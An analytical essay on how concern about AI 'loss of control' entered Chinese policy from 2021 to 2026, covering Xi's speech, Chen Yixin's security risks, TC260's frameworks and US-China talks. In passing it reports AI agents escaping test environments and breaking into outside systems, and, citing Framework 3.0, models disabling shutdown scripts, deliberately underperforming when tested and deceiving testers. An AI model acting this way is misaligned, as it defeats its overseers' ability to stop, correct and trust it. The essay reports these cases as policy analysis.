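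Chen wanted to protect the state from foreign powers that use AI effectively. In his examples, the machines did what their commanders wanted. He called for national security work to move from reacting to threats towards early warning, rapid response and "proactive shaping". Frontier-risk advocates also want the state to act early, but the early warnings Chen called for would be about hostile governments and groups.

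In June, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*. That danger does not depend on an enemy. Li also mentioned disruption to jobs, security threats and ethical lapses, and called for rapid global governance. The OECD's summary is short and machine-written, so it is a poor guide to how much weight he gave each danger. He had already called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024.

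### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

On 17 July Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, the first he had attended in person. He said that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that countries had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements that support international coordination, quotes these words from the official English text. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control.

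Xi had said much of this before. His Global AI Governance Initiative called for human control in 2023, and in April 2025 he asked the Politburo for monitoring, warning and emergency systems. The new element was the term *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, that this was Xi's first known mention of the danger in connection with AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

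Xi's phrase 防范失控, "guard against loss of control", is the second half of a principle that TC260 had added to its framework ten months earlier. His distinction between "inherent" and "derivative" risks also matches two of TC260's classes. "Guard against loss of control" was already in official use before the speech, but it is ordinary enough that the two groups of drafters could have chosen it independently.

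Xi presented loss of control as a problem for humanity, and said AI should be humanity's "trusted tool". He asked countries to oppose applying the concept of national security too broadly to AI, and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. He was evidently criticizing American technology restrictions. His emphasis on humanity was closer to the scientists' joint statements of 2023 than to Lu Chuanying's argument that existential risk belonged on the national security agenda.

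Two days later Xinhua published a commentary that made the danger sound more ordinary. It mentioned that runaway technology could harm human well-being, but its examples of what could go wrong were biased algorithms, people seeing only information that suits them, and misuse of data. As evidence that China was already acting, Xinhua cited the revised Cybersecurity Law, the rules on synthetic media and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics. None of these sets a test for whether people can still control an advanced model.

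Arcesati doubts that Xi's words show concern about misaligned AI as safety researchers understand it, because "control" has several other meanings in Chinese policy. An essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech seemed to use human control in a broader sense that included preserving human judgement and power. But Arcesati thinks Xi's reference to "inherent" risks may show that he is worried about flaws in the design of models.

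Observers at the conference also disagreed. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and recalls a leading safety researcher joking that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". But people close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin found little attention to CBRN weapons, and companies largely left loss of control out of their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

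These accounts are compatible, because a speech by Xi sets a direction that ministries and companies may take months to follow. Triolo relied mostly on panels and conversations about safety, where interest in the subject is to be expected, so Graylin's account probably better reflects what regulators were doing in July.

In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind American ones, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China needs to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead on governance. On this account, officials would have taken up the subject as Chinese laboratories advanced, even if no scholar had called it a security threat.

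### Escaped agents and a regulator's warning

In July, agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

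The second incident involved one of China's own leading models, so a Chinese official could not blame it on American carelessness as easily as the first. Both incidents were small compared with the catastrophes that advocates fear, but they showed that a model could get past its restrictions without seeking power or being more intelligent than people.

On 10 September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned of both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Chinese regulators had rarely discussed that combination outside TC260's frameworks. The warning was closer to the advocates' concerns than most of the CAC's rules for companies, which dealt mainly with content.

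### Chen Yixin's six risks

Three days later the CAC's official journal published an article by Chen Yixin with very different priorities. In the same journal in 2023, Chen had warned about attacks on infrastructure, political rumours and foreign control of core technologies. All three returned in the new article. The financial news service Gelonghui gives his six risks in Chinese:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political system and ideology.
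- AI makes cyberattacks easier, cheaper and more automatic.
- Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
- Some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access to technology.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility make society harder to govern.
- AI changes how countries fight wars.

Under the second risk, Chen cited two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in hacking that endangered China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or discuss China's own cyber operations.

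The six risks do not include an AI system escaping human control or helping with biological weapons. Chen comes closest to loss of control under espionage, but there he warns about other people taking over the permissions that open-source agents such as OpenClaw have on a user's device.

According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. He also wanted more research on chips and software. The platform and the laws could help prevent loss of control if developers had to report how their models behave in tests. More domestic chips would not help with that, and could speed up the development of more powerful systems.

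Cowhig (2026) translates the opening of the article, in which Chen tells officials to implement the holistic approach to national security. Chen then summarises Xi's views on AI, listing its strategic importance first and the well-being of all humanity, as a purpose of developing AI, third. The six risks, by contrast, are mostly dangers to the Chinese state and society. Caixin reports that Chen linked AI governance to the Five-Year Plan's goal of modernising the national security system. Rao (2026) points out in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen's warnings came while Beijing was refusing to slow AI development.

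| Speech or article | What needs protection | From what | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, April | The Chinese state | Hostile powers and groups, and rivals' military AI | Early warning, rapid response and "proactive shaping" |
| Li, June | Humanity | Loss of control if regulation comes too late | Rapid global governance |
| Xi, July | Humanity | Loss of control and malicious use | Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency systems; a global framework |
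| Chen, September | The political system, infrastructure and sensitive data | Hostile forces, spies, powerful American models and technology controls | Security reviews, a monitoring platform, domestic technology and new laws |

China's top two leaders spoke of losing control of AI as a danger to everyone, but Chen, whose ministry is responsible for national security, wrote mainly about foreign enemies. His September list left out loss of control, though Xi had named it two months earlier. Either Chen did not see it as a matter for his ministry, or he thought other dangers were more urgent.

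### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260 released Framework 3.0 the day after Chen's article, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. Framework 3.0 borrows heavily from Xi's speech. Xinhua reports that the framework's guiding principle is to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable, which was one of the speech's four points. The principle on preventing loss of control repeats Xi's words about laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and now includes the 2021 norm that AI should always remain under human control.

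TC260 also changed how it describes the danger. In 2024 it presented AI escaping control as a future possibility. It still lists that possibility among the derivative risks, but it now describes related behaviour as a fault in existing models. In the section on model safety, which also covers invented facts, TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task. It may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

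A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment. Others exploited flaws in the test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models, but the last example closely resembles that summer's attack on Hugging Face.

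The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt AI systems, and to trust safety tests. The Beijing signatories had proposed a red line against deception in 2024 for much the same reason. Regulators may therefore need evidence from other sources, such as monitoring after release or research into models' internal workings.

In a separate passage on cyberattacks, TC260 considers agents that attack computer systems unprompted. An agent with a legitimate task might decide that breaking into a system was the best way to complete it. TC260 warns that this could cause large, unexpected cyber incidents. The danger lies between Chen's hackers and the scientists' runaway AI, because the agent causes the kind of damage that security officials already fear, but no hostile user is directing it.

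In the preface, TC260 goes further and writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. This was the central argument of the 2021 paper by Gao Wen's group. Framework 2.0 had warned of a sudden "leap" in intelligence without giving a cause, and the new preface names self-improvement as the cause. Framework 3.0 also covers self-improvement and deception, two subjects from the Beijing red lines that Framework 1.0 had left out.

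TC260 also commits to studying internationally agreed rules for AI's "catastrophic risks". It asks for timely action against dangers to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. It includes both the state and humanity without ranking them, much as Wang Yingchun had done in his commentary on the previous version. Xi had emphasised humanity, while Chen had emphasised the state.

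The drafters repeat the warning that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but they now criticise closed models too. A closed model's developer sets the safety rules alone, and outsiders have trouble checking them. The criticism is fair, though it also suits China, whose companies are known for open models.

The principle on loss of control now emphasises the behaviour of agents, and a nine-page appendix explains how to manage their risks. The joint guidelines of May had already named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents. An agent that exceeds its permissions is a practical problem that engineers can work on now. But with this added detail, a company could claim to have followed the principle by limiting what its office assistant is allowed to open, without examining whether its most advanced model could escape.

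TC260's examples also weaken CAICT's argument that loss of control deserved a lower priority because it seemed remote. They show that some of the relevant abilities and behaviour appeared earlier than CAICT's ranking suggested, though they do not refute its estimate, because the incidents involved much weaker systems than the AGI CAICT had in mind. Martin points out that the framework is still guidance, not law.

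### What advocates measured and proposed

Among frontier-risk advocates, Concordia AI collected evidence through a platform that independently evaluates the safety of frontier models. Its report on the first quarter, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An update on 12 August reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so a change of method could account for part of the rise.

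The difference between misuse and loss of control may reflect what companies have reason to fix. Chinese developers already test and filter harmful answers because regulators check them, and some of that work also helps against dangerous requests, but nobody required developers to test whether a model would resist shutdown.

Concordia AI also held a forum on frontier and agentic AI safety at the Shanghai conference. Its speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. The forum discussed AI that improves itself, a subject that also appeared in TC260's preface two months later. Zhou chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety, so the committee had at least one direct connection to that discussion. But the subject was widely discussed by then, and the drafters could have taken it from many other places.

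Other advocates continued to describe a danger to humanity. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi said at an online event with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented. Graylin and colleagues report that Zeng's institute in Beijing has built a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench, which covers catastrophic and existential risks.

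In Shanghai, Zhou presented a plan for testing models and agents throughout their development. Triolo thinks Zhou's laboratory may be the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. But he found little public evidence that it had any legal power to demand access to another company's model before release, or that its results automatically influenced regulators. The laboratory also develops its own models, so competitors might hesitate to give it access voluntarily.

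### From guidance towards law

Chinese companies had published little about the safety of their models. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them. Several leading companies did more that autumn:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company.
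- DeepSeek hired outside evaluators to test V4 Pro for the risk of loss of control.
- Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China had predicted in July that Xi's speech would lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. The companies' actions fit that prediction, but they also had commercial reasons to reassure foreign customers, and China was introducing new export controls on AI at the same time. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University gave them another reason for caution when it tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

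State media kept combining the new language with older concerns. On 4 November, a contributor to *People's Daily* began an essay on cybersecurity with Xi's questions from Shanghai about how people should live with thinking machines. Later that month, after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the official Chinese account mentioned preventing AI's "security risks" and keeping AI under human control in the same line.

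A general AI law, which articles in state media had called premature in April, also became more likely. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October covered new drafts of an AI law by legal experts. By 1 December, Thorbecke reports, officials had announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI.

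Such a law could give regulators power over finished products and also over research and training, where a loss of control might begin. Chen, the security minister, had asked for similarly broad laws in September, so he and the legal scholars now both wanted legislation, but for different reasons. If legislators start from Chen's six risks, they could leave out the duty to prevent loss of control that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had proposed early in the year.

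## Did the security language move the texts?

Between 2021 and 2026, human control over AI went from one line in an ethics document to a principle of Framework 2.0, and then into a speech by Xi. In roughly the last two of those years, some scholars were arguing that frontier risk threatened national security. Their argument may have helped, but four other things could have produced the same change. Chinese scientists had standing with officials and ties to foreign colleagues, whether or not they used security language. The government wanted a seat in the global governance of AI. The Party had long demanded that technology be controllable. And AI systems became more capable and sometimes got past their restrictions.

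All five explanations may be partly true. The table lists the different evidence to expect if each were the main cause.

| Main cause | Timing | Wording | Authors | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' security framing | Texts change after the essays of December 2024 to March 2025 | Loss of control and AI-assisted weapons appear as threats to national security | Security scholars or agencies take part | Duties for developers, because national security brings laws and responsible agencies |
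| Scientists' standing and foreign ties | Texts change after the joint warnings of 2023 | Technical ideas from safety research, such as self-replication and deception | Scientists and laboratories take part | Mostly guidance and voluntary standards |
| A seat in global governance | Texts appear around summits and UN meetings | Humanity, cooperation and the UN | Diplomats and senior officials lead | Declarations that bind nobody |
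| The older demand for controllable technology | Texts appear before 2023 | "Safe, reliable and controllable", often with self-reliance | Any ministry could write them | Strongest for content and supply chains |
| New capabilities and incidents | Texts change soon after new models or accidents | Particular things that models have done | Technical bodies lead | Emergency measures that grow stricter |

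### The Party's classification came first

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired the first meeting of the new Party leadership's National Security Commission and called for faster modernisation of the national security system, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). Newsday's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) quotes the official wording of the commission's call for officials to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The Party's highest security body had therefore taken up AI more than a year before the Third Plenum and about 18 months before the CICIR essay.

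The commission mentioned AI together with internet data, right after political security, which suggests that it was worried about online speech and leaks, and probably not about runaway AI. But it had already decided that AI is a security matter, which is what a securitizing move is supposed to establish.

The Third Plenum's July 2024 classification of AI safety under public security also came before the three arguments of December 2024 to March 2025. The CICIR scholars cited the plenum's decision as their authority, and Lu Chuanying appealed to Xi's doctrine. On this evidence, doctrine shaped the advocacy, and the scholars argued about what belonged in a category the Party had already created.

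Some academics had written about AI and national security earlier, but mainly about other dangers, so they do not change this order of events.

The essays also came too late to influence Framework 1.0, which TC260 published in September 2024. That version already covered both AI-assisted weapons and AI that tries to take control from people, so the essays could not have introduced either danger to the framework. They could have contributed to the new principle in Framework 2.0 a year later.

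This test has a weakness, because Chinese experts also advise officials in private. Gao Wen's 2021 paper on AGI came out of a project the Academy of Engineering funded, and officials may have received more from it than the journal printed. Someone could have made the national security case privately years before anyone published it. If so, the order of publication would make the advocates look less influential than they were. But Gao's group did not make that case in the paper it published.

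### How "human control" reached Xi's speech

The best way to trace an idea through Chinese policy is to follow a distinctive phrase. Sheehan traced "algorithmic recommendation" back through state media to the Party's 2017 backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The clause 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control", can be traced the same way. It appears verbatim in the 2021 Ethical Norms, the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and Xi's July 2026 speech.

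| Date | Text | What the text asks for | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | AI "always under human control" | Ethics, beside users' right to refuse or stop an AI service |
| July 2023 | Chinese ambassador's speech to the UN Security Council | People able to stop AI at critical moments | International security |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | The 2021 clause, now addressed to developers | Diplomacy, beside explainable models and accurate data |
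| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Human control in government and other sensitive sectors | Cybersecurity guidance that lists loss of control under ethics |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Prevention of loss of control, with final decisions left to people | A principle for the whole framework |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech | The 2021 clause, with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Global governance, under the heading of "secure and controllable" AI |

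The clause entered policy through the 2021 ethical norms. Their text, in CSET's translation, describes them as a more detailed version of the principles that the same committee issued in 2019, which included "safe and controllable". The committee thus took the Party's older demand for controllable technology and specified that people should control the machine.

Few readers in 2021 seem to have connected the norms with catastrophe. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* emphasised users' rights and control over data, and noted that the guidelines suited Beijing's campaign to limit the influence of large technology companies. Still, Sheehan told Colville that before ChatGPT, the science ministry was the only part of the government that mentioned losing human control over AI.

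Ethics and security already overlapped in 2021, however. Gao's paper on AGI appeared in the same issue of the engineering journal as *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021), which the editors placed in a section about AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development. The ethics paper recommended a framework combining ethics, law and policy, and room for everyone with an interest in AI *anquan* to discuss it publicly. It also recommended that China help write international rules, so that its AI industry would have better opportunities abroad. Gao had therefore worked on ethics, *anquan* and China's place in the world before the norms appeared.

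Arms control is another possible origin, since diplomats had spent years discussing whether people must keep control over autonomous weapons. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) concentrated on military AI in their paper on the "global security governance" of AI for Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. China had also given the UN position papers on military AI and on AI ethics, according to China Daily (2023). The 2023 Initiative's emphasis on human control could have come from any of these discussions, but its wording most likely came from the Ethical Norms, which contain the identical Chinese clause.

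In a November 2023 commentary, the state-run China Daily wrote that the ideas in the paper on managing AI risks by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan and others were "echoed in the Initiative". By the commentary's own dates, the paper appeared on 24 October, six days after Xi announced the Initiative. The Initiative's drafters may have known of the scientists' concerns from earlier appeals, but the newspaper was using famous scientists to support a policy that China had already announced.

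The next step is better documented. In early November 2023, TC260 held a week of standards meetings, where Gao Lin, director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, asked participants to use the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC. Ten months later, TC260 published Framework 1.0 and said it was meant to implement the Initiative. The idea had therefore passed from an ethics committee to a diplomatic initiative and then to the cybersecurity standards committee before scholars published the three security arguments.

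The clause's meaning broadened over time. In 2021 it sounded like a promise to users, and in 2023 it became a task for developers. Xi made it the aim of a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that would "strengthen the line of security", in the official English of *Full text* (Xi, 2026). That is clearly security language, but Xi immediately went on to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This was a complaint about other countries, and it would have fit poorly with a declaration that loss of control threatened the Chinese state.

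Ethics also remained a topic after Xi spoke. Xinhua lists an international action plan on AI ethics among the documents that came out of the same conference. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University wrote about the changing risks of superintelligence for a forum at the conference, and proposed "ethical responses" in their title.

### Wording and legal force

Advocates who change a text sometimes leave a recognisable phrase in it, as Tencent did with "deep synthesis". No such phrase from the security essays seems to appear in the frameworks. The more distinctive ideas that TC260 adopted, such as models that copy themselves, seek power or deceive their testers, come from technical research on AI safety, so the wording suggests that scientists influenced the frameworks more than the security essays did.

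The frameworks' use of "national security" also fits the security explanation poorly. Framework 1.0 used the term for AI-assisted weapons but not for loss of control, and Framework 2.0, published after the essays, described the danger of such weapons in international terms. Framework 3.0 came closer to what Lu had wanted by calling for action against dangers to both national security and human survival. But by then Xi had spoken and several models had escaped their test environments, so TC260 had more recent reasons to use stronger language.

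Although the texts do not use the phrase "national security", the essays may still have influenced them. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee under the CAC, and its frameworks have *anquan* in their titles. A drafter there could accept that loss of control endangers the state and see no need to write it down.

The security explanation fits less well when we look at which texts are legally binding. National security is an attractive framing because it brings laws, agencies and duties, but frontier risk has mostly been addressed in non-binding guidance. When TC260's technical document of February 2024 became a national standard, the passage on AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons was dropped, even though no danger is easier to describe as a security threat. The binding rules that come closest to preventing a loss of control are those requiring ethics reviews of AI research, a procedure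 that the science ministry created.

The Party's classification had one practical result. After the plenum grouped AI with disasters, epidemics and industrial accidents, the emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI safety among the risks officials should monitor. Security doctrine is supposed to shape government plans in this way, though the plan did not specify which AI dangers to look for.

The essays may have had more effect on how people explained the texts. Wang Yingchun's September 2025 commentary connected national security with humanity's long-term survival, much as Lu had for Party readers seven months earlier. Wang may never have read Lu's essay, but by then an official who wanted a security argument for the new principle could easily find one.

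### The three other explanations

The Party had long demanded controllable technology, which helps explain why nobody had to argue over the word "controllable". Arcesati, in DigiChina's collection, lists political control, cybersecurity and domestic technology as possible meanings, and an official could approve of the word with any of these in mind.

Even "loss of control" could refer to weak systems. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, and he worried about deepfake fraud more than weapons. He was also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security tools, so his warning had commercial value. The old formula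 therefore explains why the word was acceptable, but not why TC260 wrote about models that copy themselves and seek power.

China's wish for a seat in global governance fits the dates of its diplomatic texts much better than the advocates' security language does. Xi announced the Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the advocates launched CnAISDA at the Paris summit. In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization alongside a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Geopolitechs (2025). A year later Xi raised loss of control in a speech on global governance, in which he also celebrated the new organisation. Sheehan told Colville that from 2023 the Party's top bodies wanted a more direct role in AI governance because they had come to see it as a matter of national power and geopolitical position, rather than mainly of managing public opinion.

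This explanation accounts for the emphasis on humanity and the shortage of binding rules. It is less convincing for domestic work that brings China little prestige. A government that only wanted a seat at international meetings would not have needed to ask TC260 for a standard on grading AI risks, or to include AI in a plan for Chinese emergency officials.

The timing of the second and third frameworks best matches the arrival of new capabilities. In its announcement of Framework 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC attributed the revision to the previous year's rapid progress. Framework 3.0 describes specific incidents in which models had resisted shutdown or broken into outside systems. The success of Chinese developers also mattered because, as Singer and colleagues point out, after DeepSeek's R1 a serious accident could start in a Chinese laboratory. Chinese leaders might find that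 more troublesome than an accident involving a foreign model that most citizens cannot use.

Advances in AI capabilities cannot explain everything, though. The clause on human control predates ChatGPT by more than a year. The effect of an incident also depends on how people interpret it. CAICT's experts knew that OpenAI's o3 had resisted shutdown in tests, and they still gave loss of control a lower priority. A year later, TC260's drafters treated similar behaviour as a fault in existing models. Scientists who had warned about such behaviour for years gave officials a way to understand it, so their influence and the progress of AI probably reinforced each other.

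### What is known about the advocates' intentions

No leading frontier-risk advocate seems to have said in a public interview or essay that they chose security terms to persuade officials. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews about the origins of CnAISDA. Their account describes the founders' networks, worries and ambitions in detail but does not quote any of them on this choice. Any claim that the advocates adopted security language as a strategy is therefore an inference.

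Li Yan of CICIR came closest to stating a purpose when calling in 2024 for a practical framework for AI and national security. But the framework was meant to help the state deal with AI threats in general, and Li Yan did not present it as a way to gain attention for loss of control.

Lu is the most likely to have fitted his argument to his audience, since he described existential risk differently to Party readers and to Alibaba. But he may have held one consistent view and been answering different questions.

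Most of the other advocates did not change their language. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi became known for warning of dangers to humanity, and Xue and Zeng were still speaking in international terms in 2026. The three security arguments came from a security think tank, an international relations scholar and researchers at a think tank under the science ministry. Security language therefore became more common after 2024 largely because new people joined the discussion, and some of them would have used that language about any serious danger.

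*Anquan* means both safety and security, so an English translation can also make it look as if an author chose one over the other when they didn't. Only a longer phrase such as *guojia anquan*, "national security", is good evidence that the author meant to bring the state's security into the argument.

Political pressure makes motives even harder to judge. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Experts have much more freedom before the leadership has formed a clear opinion. By that reasoning, the warnings of 2021 to 2023 are better evidence of their authors' beliefs than the security essays, which came after the plenum had set an official line.

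### How much Chinese experts influence policy

Singer and colleagues make the strongest case that the advocates mattered. They call Fu, Yao, Xue and Zeng policy entrepreneurs, people who use their connections and reputation to promote an idea until the government takes it up. They describe academics as one of the main ways policy ideas reach the Chinese leadership, and think Xi's words to the Politburo in April 2025 may show the group's influence.

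The case for expert influence looks stronger in light of Xi's later speech. Xue, a leading advocate, chaired the committee that wrote the Ethical Norms, which brought the clause on human control into policy five years before Xi repeated it in Shanghai. Xue's part in the exact wording is unknown, but this is still better evidence of influence than anything connected with the security essays.

After Zhipu signed the voluntary international commitments in Seoul, an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry produced a Chinese version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues conclude that safety ideas spread most easily between countries when they complement national interests. If they are right, whether an idea fits what the government already wants may matter more than whether its supporters call it ethics or security.

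They also qualify their claim, describing the group's position as a minority view within Chinese AI policy. In June 2025 they thought it was still unclear whether the founders could turn their new prominence into domestic rules.

Geopolitechs is more doubtful, and said in September 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". This is one observer's brief judgement of the whole AI governance debate, without a study of particular cases. It fits the campaign for a general AI law, which scholars had pursued for two years without success. But Geopolitechs also says that TC260 gathered contributions from across the AI community for Framework 1.0 and aimed for consensus.

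The two accounts largely concern different kinds of influence. An expert on a drafting committee can propose wording directly, without relying on an official to read a published essay and act on it. Xue had that opportunity in 2021, and Zhou Bowen has had it since March 2026 as chair of TC260's working group on AI safety. Lu and the CICIR scholars made the security case in journals, where their influence is hardest to detect and was probably weaker.

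Even a seat on the committee gives limited influence, since the 2026 priorities for Zhou's group did not name loss of control.

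## What the security language did to international cooperation

Nearly all of China's frontier-risk advocates want their country to work with other countries, including the United States, on AI safety. Security language could make that harder. Once a danger counts as a national security matter, officials whose job is to protect China from other states become partly responsible for it, and they have good reason not to share what they know.

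### How it could harm or help

The most direct danger is that a government that treats frontier risk as a security matter may classify its safety tests and accident reports, which would keep other countries from learning from them. The United States already does some of this. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), American nuclear laboratories have assessed since April 2024, in Top Secret conditions, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified test of hacking ability. A sound reason for such secrecy is that a published test can show attackers what to look for.

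Security officials might also take over the talks, though few of them know how to test a model. Foreign governments might suspect that Chinese officials who speak of AI "safety" mean political control, partly because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

Security language could also change what people fear. To a scientist, runaway AI is a hazard that China and America share, like an epidemic. But an official who hears that AI threatens the nation may think first of American AI and decide that the best protection is a stronger Chinese model.

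The security language could also help cooperation. Chinese officials take a political risk when they discuss a sensitive technology with Americans, and a Party decision that counts AI safety as a public security problem lets them say they are carrying out policy. Arms control also offers a model for cooperation between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union used hotlines, agreed definitions and inspections to limit their nuclear weapons, even while aiming thousands at each other.

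### Geneva and Lima

These were the main official contacts between the United States and China on AI from 2024 to 2026:

| Date | Occasion | Who dealt with AI for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
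| May 2026 | Trump's visit to Beijing | Xi | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade talks in the United States | Officials in the economic and trade talks | First round of the new dialogue |
| September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington | Xi | A further round and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Xi | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, by the American account |

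Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration pushed hard to discuss AI safety and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented American export controls on chips. They became willing to talk after realising that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and that they would give up little by talking.

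The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Asia Society criticizes both sides for not giving the job to an institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Both accounts can be true, since a delegation can include technical experts and still have nobody who can commit the government to a test.

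Diplomats responsible for relations with America led the Chinese side, so neither account supports the fear that China's security officials would take over. The American delegation came closer to being led by security officials, because one of its two leaders was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding between the two countries on AI. It shows that the arms control model can produce an agreement on AI. Both governments already understood the danger of accidental nuclear war, and neither had to reveal anything about its AI models. But the leaders set out no way for either side to check that the other was complying.

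The Lima statement came before the security essays of December 2024 to March 2025, so the essays cannot have caused it. Lu Chuanying later cited nuclear command, an issue the two presidents had already settled in principle, as an example of why AI threatens national security.

### Britain talks to the arms control department

American officials lost interest in 2025. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked AI safety and said they would concentrate on winning. A second round of talks never got onto the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). At the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Xi told Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, AI Safety in China reported, but formal talks about AI risks did not resume until 2026.

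Britain and China held a dialogue on AI in May 2025, and the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side. Asia Society thinks a government's choice of department is a sign of how it understands the problem. This choice suggests that the ministry saw AI at least partly as a danger comparable to weapons.

This was probably an advantage for cooperation. Arms control diplomats are used to negotiating with rivals about things that could kill large numbers of people. The British had also moved towards security language, renaming their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. A single dialogue is limited evidence, but it shows that China could treat AI as an arms control matter and still discuss it with one of America's closest allies.

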